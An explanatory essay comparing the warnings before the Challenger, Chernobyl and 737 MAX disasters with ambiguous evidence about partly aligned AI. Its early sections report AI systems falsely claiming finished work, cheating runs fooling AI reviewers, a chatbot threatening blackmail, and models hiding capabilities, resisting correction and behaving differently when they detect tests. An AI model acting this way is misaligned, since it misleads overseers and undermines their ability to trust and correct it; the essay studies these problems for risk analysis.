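# How warning signs about partly aligned AI compare with O-ring, reactor and 737 MAX data

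## What is being compared, and what makes a warning ambiguous?

A warning sign is an observation, made beforehand, that bears on whether a harm will occur. Measurable warning signs preceded three of the most studied engineering disasters: the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, both in 1986, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also collect warning signs about whether their systems pursue what people want of them. They look at behaviour in tests, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, partial readings of its internal workings and incidents in use. Specialists looking at the same evidence often disagree about whether it shows a danger at all. This contrast raises the worry that a company could release a seriously flawed AI system, over the objections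 of people who know it well, more easily than NASA could launch a rocket with a bad seal.

### The three disasters

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber O-rings should have held back the burning gas. Cold rubber springs back slowly after compression, and the air at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Engineers had found heat damage on O-rings when they took apart boosters from earlier flights, and this damage pointed to the fault.

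Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its turbine generator. About thirty plant workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely. In RBMK reactors like this one, extra steam in the core could raise the power, which made more steam. The emergency shutdown rods had graphite sections that could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in its 1992 reassessment that the insertion of these rods was the most likely final event. Soviet engineers had identified the rod effect in 1983 at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania.

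Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that a sensor on each aircraft gave false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and that Boeing's MCAS software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Lion Air sensor was off by 21 degrees (Keneally, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, 2019). The same fault had set off MCAS on the aircraft's flight the day before (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design*, 2019). That flight was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but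 did not. Because it landed safely, people can read it as either a warning or reassurance.

### Alignment and partly aligned AI

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. OpenAI, for example, publishes tests that measure how well its models follow its written specification for their behavior. Some definitions are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

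Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant for bookkeeping. The assistant enters invoices correctly, writes polite reminders to late payers and catches errors the owner missed. But sometimes, when an account does not balance, it reports the month as reconciled without mentioning the gap. The assistant may be careless with hard cases, or training may have taught it to make its work look finished. An AI like this is partly aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended in most observed cases but has a known or suspected flaw in what it pursues.

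Real systems have behaved in much the same way. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both since superseded. On large tasks that were hard to check, they would stop early and claim to have finished. The author did not suspect deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden goal, and in many cases could not tell whether the cause was misalignment or a lack of skill. The author still thought the tendency would end in catastrophe if nobody solved it. Many people, especially AI company employees, consider the same models well aligned.

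Warnings are ambiguous partly because the word "intend" is. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody fixes the meaning beforehand, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. Großmann therefore distinguishes misalignment from harm, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. A test that looked only at eventual consequences would relabel it as misaligned if Transformers later did severe damage. Großmann's preferred standard resembles negligence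 law, which judges an act by what people could have known when they did it.

Investigators could work backwards from *Challenger*'s wreckage to a faulty joint. But a harmful AI incident does not by itself show that the system was misaligned, nor does a year without incidents show that it was aligned.

### Ambiguity as a ratio

An ambiguous warning is an observation that informed people can reasonably read either as a sign of serious danger or as harmless. *Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) uses a similar term, "ambiguous threat", for a sign that may or may not mean a catastrophe is coming. It applies the term to the foam damage on the wing of *Columbia*, the shuttle that NASA lost in 2003.

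Probability theory makes the idea more exact. The likelihood ratio of an observation is:

probability of the observation if the danger is real ÷ probability of the observation if the danger is absent

On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence affects how probable a hypothesis is only through ratios of this kind. How surprising the observation is in itself makes no difference. Two smoke alarms show the effect:

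- Alarm A sounds in 95% of fires and on 1% of nights without a fire. Its ratio is 95 ÷ 1 = 95.
- Alarm B sounds in 95% of fires and, because toast sets it off, on 90% of nights without a fire. Its ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06.

We update a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the ratio. A householder who put the chance of fire at 1% should raise it to about 49% on hearing alarm A. Alarm B is just as loud and just as good at detecting fires, but its ratio is near 1, so hearing it should leave the estimate at about 1%.

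Anyone who knows the kitchen will agree that Alarm B is weak evidence. A warning is harder to interpret when people cannot agree on the two probabilities. One expert may think a false "reconciled" from the bookkeeping assistant is ten times likelier if the system is trying to look successful than if it is merely clumsy. Another may think a clumsy system would produce it just as often. The first expert's ratio is 10 and the second's is 1, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the rule still holds for each person's own probabilities when a scientific community does not share them. In a different kind of dispute, people agree on the ratio, and so on what the warning means, but disagree about the danger because they began with different views of how likely it was.

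### Five sources of ambiguity

The most familiar source of ambiguity is scarce or noisy data. With only a few observations, chance can produce a pattern or hide one, and estimates of the ratio are imprecise. NASA had flown only two dozen shuttle missions before *Challenger*'s last flight. At Chernobyl, the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the reserve of control rods in the core, which was relevant to safety, and it became unreliable during the test. More and better measurements can reduce this kind of ambiguity.

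Sometimes the data are clear enough, but people dispute how the sign would lead to harm. For the shuttle, that path was on record by 1980, when NASA's list of critical parts stated that failure of the booster joint could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. The path is less clear for an early version of a leading chatbot that sent a user threats of blackmail and hacking, which nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear whether such instances foreshadow more harmful behaviour that could contribute to a loss of human control. Staged tests are similarly ambiguous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that models hid capabilities and resisted correction in tests. It treats this finding as a reason to deal urgently with strategic deception before developers give more capable systems greater freedom to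 act, but not as evidence that released models are malicious.

People may also agree on what a sign means but have no agreed threshold for acting on it, and a better estimate of the ratio will not supply one. Engineers treat the choice of threshold as a separate problem, and Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* offers a method for optimising it. Thresholds can shift even when the sign is physical damage. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, kept increasing the amount of O-ring damage they considered acceptable as tests and flights confirmed more of it.

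For alignment, even how to measure it is in dispute. When OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model available, the commentary *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* questioned what the company meant by "aligned" and why it ranked its model above a competitor's. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a deliberately low threshold for including misbehaviour in a developer's risk reports, so that they include possible warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. That threshold would determine what a developer reports, but not what should stop a release.

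The measure itself may also be unreliable. A test can count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but alignment concerns what the model pursues, which its refusal rate may not reflect. The Redwood Research essay gives an example from its author's use of AI reviewers to check AI work, where runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better. Physical instruments can also mislead, as the Lion Air sensor did. But the 737 MAX had a second sensor on the other side of the fuselage, and comparing the two could expose a fault. Researchers have no such reference instrument for a model's aims.

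The last source of ambiguity is test awareness, which has no counterpart in O-rings or reactors. An O-ring stiffens in a test rig just as it would on the launch pad, but an AI model may recognise, openly or not, that it could be under evaluation and may behave differently. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after further training on texts that describe evaluation procedures. Measured safety can therefore rise without any change in how the model behaves elsewhere. If a flawed model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a good result is nearly as probable with the flaw as without it, and the ratio falls towards 1. Repeating the test does not help, because every run has the same defect.

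### Concealment and disregard

A clear warning can still fail if someone withholds it from the people who need it (concealment), or if the people responsible know of it and ignore it (disregard). According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee's report alleged that Boeing had a "culture of concealment" and withheld crucial information from the US aviation regulator, its customers and 737 MAX pilots. The Chernobyl rods are a case of disregard. The reactor's chief design engineer told other plants about the rods' effect and promised design changes, but made none. The Soviet account to foreign experts in August 1986 later concealed the fault by leaving it out.

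One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the decision-makers would still have disagreed about the danger if they had all read the complete record beforehand. If so, the warning was ambiguous. If they would have agreed that there was a danger, the next question is whether they had actually seen the record. The Presidential Commission applied a similar test to *Challenger*. It found that those who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the contractor's initial written advice against launching below 53°F, and that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The distinction also matters afterwards, because anyone who ignored a clear warning has a motive to call it ambiguous.

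### The argument in four steps

The worry about partly aligned AI rests on a chain of claims:

1. The warnings before the engineering disasters were physical and measurable.
2. Evidence about whether an AI system is aligned is more ambiguous.
3. Ambiguity makes dissent easier to override, an override being a decision to proceed against a stated objection from people with relevant knowledge.
4. Ambiguity therefore makes irreversible mistakes more likely, meaning decisions whose harm nobody can undo by withdrawing or repairing the system afterwards.

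Whether ambiguous evidence favours those who want to press ahead depends on how people and organisations behave. Someone could therefore accept that AI evidence is more ambiguous than engineering evidence and still deny that the ambiguity has this effect. CBS News' *Facing Ambiguous Threats*, a digest of the article by Roberto and colleagues, offers one mechanism: when a threat is not obvious, people dismiss data that contradict what they already believe. Its example is the drug company Merck, which played down unclear early data linking its painkiller Vioxx to cardiovascular risks.

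The burden of proof also matters a great deal. This is the rule, stated or assumed, about whether someone must show safety or danger before a decision goes ahead. An observation with a ratio near 1 doesn't help whichever side has the burden, whether that is objectors who must show danger or a developer who must show safety.

To conclude that irreversible mistakes would follow, we must also assume that some of the overridden objections concern harms that would outlast the system itself. Regulators were able to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash, which prevented a third from the same cause, but 346 people had already died. Whether there would be time for a similar order against a flawed AI system depends on what the system can do, how widely people rely on it, and how hard its flaws are to see.

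## How clear was the O-ring evidence before the Challenger launch?

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to fly. They could explain how cold would weaken the booster joint, and a laboratory test and one alarming flight supported their explanation, but they could not say how likely the joint was to fail. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice before midnight.

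### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a steel tube in four segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The bottom rim of one segment, the tang, slotted into a U-shaped channel, the clevis, on top of the segment below. Each booster had three of these "field joints," so each shuttle had six. Two rubber O-rings a little over a quarter of an inch thick ran around each joint to seal the gap between tang and clevis. The primary ring was nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary ring sat behind it as a backup. Putty inside the joint was meant to keep hot gas off the rubber.

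At ignition, gas pressed on the putty, the putty squeezed the air in front of the primary ring, and the air forced the ring into the gap. This had to happen quickly because the same pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the gap at the primary ring could grow by 0.029 inches (0.7 mm), nearly all of it within 0.6 seconds.

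Assembly compressed the rings, and cold rubber recovers its shape slowly, so a cold ring might not expand fast enough to keep the gap sealed as it widened. A ring that stays compressed can also fill its groove completely, which keeps gas from getting behind it and pushing it into place. The Commission's investigators found that a compressed ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times as responsive as one at 30°F (−1°C).

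Used O-rings showed two forms of heat damage. Erosion is the loss of rubber where hot gas, often a narrow jet through a hole in the putty, has burned the ring. A sealed ring can lose some rubber and still hold. Blow-by is gas escaping past a ring that has not yet sealed, which leaves soot behind the ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, considered blow-by much more serious because the ring burns away faster before it has sealed.

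In January 1985 NASA launched flight 51-C after a severe cold spell, with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), and the boosters came back with the worst blow-by yet. Thiokol engineers then tested how well the rubber recovered by squeezing a ring between two metal plates and drawing the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint. The ring never lost contact at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

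The test gave a bad result at 75°F as well as at 50°F. The 2.4-second gap at 75°F was four times as long as the joint took to open, yet shuttles had flown safely at that temperature. Because the plates had no gas pressure to push the ring into place, the test showed that colder rubber was slower but not when a real joint would leak. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, cited contrary evidence from two trials at 30°F, in which pressurised gas sealed a full-size ring before a joint would have opened. When the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, questioned him, Mulloy agreed that the trials had not used an actual joint.

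### How damage became normal

The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and no field joint came back with deeper erosion before *Challenger*. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that capable people saw such damage and kept flying because the signals of danger were mixed or weak, and eventually routine.

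Signals were mixed when clean flights followed a damaged one, persuading engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. After the 1981 erosion, NASA found no damage in any field joint it recovered until February 1984. Signals were weak when the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. After flight 51-C, Thiokol told NASA that cold had made blow-by more likely, but it also described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Signals became routine when damage was so common that it seemed normal. Eight of the nine flights between 51-C and *Challenger* had damage in the exhaust nozzle joints.

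Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from expected performance as acceptable, though outsiders would find it alarming. She finds the same process behind the foam strike that destroyed *Columbia*. Each step toward the *Challenger* launch could look reasonable to the people taking it. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so the company judged erosion tolerable on a margin of about 5%. Then a primary ring from a nozzle joint on flight 51-B was found to have lost 0.171 inches and never to have sealed. NASA blamed a pre-launch leak check whose pressure had been too low to reveal a badly seated ring. Mulloy formally barred further launches until the problem was addressed, then waived the bar for six flights in a row.

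Some insiders thought the evidence was clear. In 1978 and 1979 NASA engineers wrote memos objecting to the joint's design, and one warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that if the 51-B failure happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. But these objections applied to every flight. NASA headquarters heard the history of the damage in August 1985, along with Thiokol's advice that it was safe to continue, and the flights went on. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times, so anyone who wanted to stop one launch needed a reason that had not applied to those flights.

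### The pattern in the flight record

The cold was such a reason, and the flight record supported it. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, having lost one pair at sea. The Presidential Commission published the joint temperature and damage for each flight, which give these counts:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with field-joint damage |
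|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, against 3 of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission wrote 3 of 20 because it included the flight whose boosters sank.)

Seven of the 23 flights had O-ring damage, including the four coldest. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, and 35 ways to choose four from the seven with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage is therefore 35 ÷ 8,855, or about 0.4%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the data.

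Another possible explanation for the damage was the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings before launch. NASA had raised the pressure of this check from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew more holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rubber. All four cold flights came after the increase. But among the 15 flights that had the 200-pound check, all four cold ones had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that split would be 15 ÷ 1,365, or about 1.1%.

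The choice of which joints to count makes a bigger difference. If we include the nozzle joints, 10 of the 19 warm flights had damage, and the chance that all four cold flights would be damaged if temperature had no effect rises to about 11%. It was reasonable to leave the nozzle joints out because Thiokol had more confidence in their backup seals. But an analyst who counted every burned O-ring would have found little sign that temperature mattered.

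### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. They arranged a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The main session began at 8:45 p.m.

Boisjoly argued that cold rings would seal later, when the gap might already be too wide for the backup ring to help. He later told the Presidential Commission that pushing a cold ring into the gap was like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His best flight evidence came from 51-C, where hot gas had passed the primary rings of two field joints and left jet-black grease over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone asked him to quantify the risk, and he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that flight 61-A also had soot behind its rings,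 which had been at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had far more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown.

The participants considered temperature only for flights that had damage. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the resulting plot by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The plot has seven points, one for each flight with field-joint damage, and they form a rough U. The 53°F flight had the most damaged rings, the flights in the middle had one each, and the 75°F flight had two. From this, the group concluded that past flights showed no effect of temperature. Cherry wonders whether people would have read the plot correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. The plot left out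 the 16 undamaged flights, all launched at 66°F or above, because people thought they were irrelevant.

Mulloy did not accept Thiokol's reasoning. NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

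Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the structures, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but neither persuaded them. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers were reassured by tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the deepest erosion found in a field joint. At about 11 p.m. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, rejoined the call and recommended launching. In his written statement, he conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but he called the temperature data inconclusive.

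Nobody had shown that the joint would work at the forecast temperature. In ordinary reviews, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its motor was ready to fly. This time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out how hard that would have been to prove. Five of the six cold field joints on *Challenger* held, so nobody could have correctly proved that every cold joint would fail.

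An exchange during the break in the call suggests that the burden of proof had moved. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, objected that the motor was supposedly qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was "asinine", because a mass of propellant that large would hardly cool even after hours in extreme cold. If NASA had required proof of safety, it would have needed evidence that the seals themselves worked below 40°F, and its best evidence was two trials outside a real joint. Not everyone on the call agreed that the burden had moved. Brian Russell of Thiokol thought the discussion was much like a normal readiness review, and Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

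### Estimating the risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) took up the question that Boisjoly could not answer: how likely was a disaster at 31°F (−1°C), the forecast launch temperature? They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. In its simplest form,

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bt

where *p* is the probability of damage, *t* is the temperature, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the record. If *b* is negative, damage becomes likelier as it gets colder. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, against about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C).

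*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988), an earlier study of the same flights by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, sets out the steps from a burned O-ring to the loss of a shuttle. It offers its calculation only to illustrate the method. For flights with the 200-pound leak check, it fits a logistic model with an intercept of 8.3 and a temperature slope of −0.17 per °F. This gives the primary ring in a given field joint about a 1% chance of eroding at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. After allowing for temperature, the committee found that leak-check pressure had no significant effect on erosion in the field joints.

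Erosion alone would not destroy the shuttle. About 29% of eroded primary rings had also let gas past, and in about 29% of those cases the gas had eroded the backup ring. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 8% per joint that hot gas would reach and burn the backup ring at 31°F. Disaster also required the backup ring to fail. That had never happened in flight, so the committee left its probability as an unknown. If we take Boisjoly's "jump ball" to mean even odds, the chance of disaster is about 4% per joint and 21% across the six joints, assuming that they fail independently. If the backup ring would fail only one time in ten, the chance across the six joints is about 5%.

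All of these estimates depend on a long extrapolation, since the flights ranged from 53 to 81°F and 31°F was 22 degrees below the coldest. The committee's 90% interval for the chance of erosion at 31°F ran from 50% to almost 100%. A curve fitted to warmer flights also cannot account for a danger that begins only at freezing point. About seven inches of rain had fallen on *Challenger* on the pad, and tests after the accident showed that ice in a joint could unseat the secondary ring. Hindsight bias may also have affected both studies, since the researchers knew which joint had failed when they decided what to count.

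### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, thinks the engineers could have won the argument with evidence they already had. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he examines the 13 charts that Thiokol prepared for the teleconference. None of them plotted damage against temperature, and they left out most of the launch temperatures. Their focus on blow-by also encouraged the comparison with the 75°F flight, which had blow-by but no erosion in its field joints. Tufte instead plots a total damage score for every flight against temperature on a single graph. The coldest flight scores 11 and the 75°F flight scores 4. If the engineers had shown such a graph, Tufte writes, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

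Boisjoly replied in 2002 in a paper with the philosopher Wade Robison and two of Robison's students. They say the engineers could not have drawn the graph, because they knew the O-ring temperatures of only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985 and never received them. They also object that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures, which can differ by ten degrees or more. On 51-C the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F.

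Their other main objection is that Tufte measured damage in general, when the engineers feared that a cold primary ring would fail to seal at all. Blow-by was the sign of that failure. The soot on 61-A was light grey and covered an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees, while on 51-C it was black and covered two or three times as much. They also argue that 61-A was never a counterexample. In the plate test a ring had lost contact even at 75°F, so the engineers had reason to expect some blow-by on a warm flight and much more on a cold one.

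This reply seems to me to clear the engineers of incompetence, but it does not show that the graph would have been useless. The temperatures existed, and the Commission assembled them within months. If NASA had supplied them in 1985, it would have been harder to use the 75°F flight to dismiss the rest. It is harder to say whether the graph would have stopped the launch. The managers already accepted that cold rings would seal more slowly, and they judged that the joint had enough margin. The graph could not have proved them wrong about 31°F because its data ended at 53°F.

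### How ambiguous was the evidence on the night?

NASA already recognized that a leaking field joint could destroy the shuttle. It had classified the joint as having no reliable backup since December 1982, but many managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would hold if the primary one failed.

The evidence that cold made the joint worse was much stronger in the full flight record than in what was discussed on the night's teleconference. Two hypotheses show the difference. The first expects field-joint damage on 75% of cold flights and 20% of warm ones, and the second expects it on 30% of flights at any temperature. The complete record of 23 flights is about 98 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. I chose these percentages with the data in view, so the true ratio may well be lower, but it is still far above 1. The ratio is only about 1.7 for the two flights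 whose ring temperatures the engineers knew, one cold and one warm, both with damage. The engineers had other evidence, including the plate test and the difference in the soot, but they had no way to turn it into the number that NASA asked for. Much of the ambiguity that night therefore arose because NASA had not put its data together, which a few days' work could have fixed.

Even a full analysis of past flights could not have settled whether the joint would fail at 31°F. Someone who knew the whole record could reasonably have put the chance of disaster at 5% or at 20%. At either figure, a safe flight was the most likely outcome, and the managers would probably have taken it as further proof that the joint was sound. The engineers advised only staying within the temperatures at which the joint had already flown. They could justify a delay on that basis without settling the question, but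 they lost the argument because they had to prove that the joint would fail.

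## Were the Chernobyl and 737 MAX warnings unclear, or were they withheld?

Most of these warnings were clear to the people who first saw them. Soviet physicists had measured the reactor's dangerous traits years before it exploded. Boeing had a simulator result and knew of a software fault, and after the first crash the US regulator had a forecast of more crashes. The people who had these findings often failed to act on them, or did not pass them to the operators, pilots and mechanics who needed them. Two signs could reasonably have looked harmless at first: an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant in 1975, and the Lion Air aircraft's troubled flight the day before it crashed.

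### Steam, rods and the reserve

The main source on the reactor is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7 after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. It reprints two Soviet reports from 1991, one by a state commission under N. A. Shteynberg and one by a working group that included the heads of the reactor institutes.

In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing (positive), steady (zero) or dying away (negative). Most of the neutrons appear at once, but a small share, written β, appears after a delay, which gives people and machinery time to respond. If reactivity rises above β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. Engineers therefore express reactivity in multiples of β.

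In an RBMK, water boiled as it flowed up through about 1,660 fuel channels. Graphite around the channels slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going, so the water's main effect on the reaction was to absorb neutrons, and steam absorbs fewer than liquid water does. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each extra percentage point of steam in the coolant. In the RBMK, a positive coefficient meant that more steam raised the power, which in turn produced more steam.

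The sign of the void coefficient depended on what was in the core. A fresh core held about 240 extra absorbers, and boiling away all its water would have lowered reactivity by 2β. As the fuel burned, operators removed the absorbers, and the same loss of water would then have raised reactivity by 4β to 5β. Soviet physicists measured this shift from 1973 onward. At Leningrad's first unit, the void effect went from −0.22β with 211 extra absorbers to +5.1β with 32, and measurements at two Chernobyl units were similar.

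The reactor's designers calculated that reactivity would rise by 2β as the water began to boil away and then turn negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 instead showed a rise of 5β. All the measurements came from reactors running above half power, and nobody had calculated the coefficient at the low power where the accident began.

If a rise in power could add reactivity under any operating conditions, Soviet rules required the designers to prove explicitly that the reactor was safe. The Shteynberg commission found no such proof. It also found that the designers had never submitted the required list of departures from the rules, so officially there were none to correct. One of the bodies that approved the safety report belonged, until 1984, to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

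The operating reactivity margin was the reactivity the core would gain if every control rod came out, expressed as a number of standard rods. The instructions called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power. The crew needed permission from the plant's chief engineer to operate below 26, and had to shut the reactor down at 15.

The margin shrank before the test because operators had to pull out rods to compensate for xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up in the fuel for some hours after power falls. The grid controller in Kiev also asked the plant to postpone the test, which kept the reactor at half power for hours longer than planned.

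| Time | Reactor power | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Reduction begins | 31 |
| 25 April, 07:10 | About half | 13.2 |
| 25 April, 15:20 | About half | 16.8 |
| 25 April, 23:10 | Reduction resumes | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22 | 200 MW, about 6% | 8 |

Nobody in the control room knew the last figure. Staff at another plant, Smolensk, calculated it after the accident from a magnetic tape.

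The control rods also had a defect. Each had a neutron-absorbing section above and a graphite section, the displacer, below. The displacer made the rod more effective by keeping water out of the space the absorber left when it rose, but it was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully out, the displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose at the bottom of the core while the absorber was only starting to enter at the top. At 0.4 metres per second, the graphite took about three seconds to clear the water, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

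The strength of this effect depended on the margin. Research after the accident found that, with a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown strongly lowered reactivity. With 15 rods, it removed less than β of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

At 01:23:40 on 26 April, 36 seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why, because no reading up to then had required operators to intervene. Three seconds later, the alarms for excessive power and for a rapid rise in power went off. Xenon in the middle of the core had left the upper and lower halves running almost as separate reactors, so the absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction in the lower half. Nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, a signal indicated that a fuel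 channel had burst.

Some of this sequence remains uncertain. The working group's three computer models put the surge at roughly 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. INSAG's members thought it did not really matter whether the rods finally triggered the accident, because their defect could have caused it and people had known about the defect for years. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the account's claim that a high flow of coolant had made the water boil from the very bottom of the core.

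### How the 1986 account changed

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident resulted from an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the plant's staff. INSAG found the explanation plausible, and its first report, INSAG-1, relied on it.

INSAG-7 corrected several of the charges against the crew. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 MW, although Soviet experts had said one did, and none had forbidden running all eight main pumps. The crew had followed procedure when they blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor as the turbines stopped. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system, which INSAG believed had no effect on the accident. The crew did break the rule on the margin, but INSAG now gave a different reason why this mattered. The low margin had made the void coefficient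 more positive and left the rods where inserting them would add power. INSAG still considered some of the crew's actions very ill judged, but it now put more emphasis on the reactor's design.

The Soviet delegation did not mention the rod effect. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the published rise in power from the void coefficient alone, so they proposed the rods as another source of reactivity. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

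V. P. Volkov led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which was responsible for the reactor's science. On 1 May 1986, five days after the Chernobyl explosion, he gave the institute's director an explanation that blamed the control rods and the void coefficient, and on 9 May he sent it to the country's leaders. In June the director chaired two meetings that, according to the Shteynberg commission, reduced all the causes to staff errors. This concealment came after the explosion. The evidence of what people knew beforehand comes from two other plants.

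### Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel failed at Leningrad's first unit, the first RBMK, and radioactive material escaped. Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, who have studied the accident, call it the largest of the period before Chernobyl and a precursor to it. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. Such a defect could make a channel burst, so an engineer who knew nothing else about the accident could reasonably have believed the explanation.

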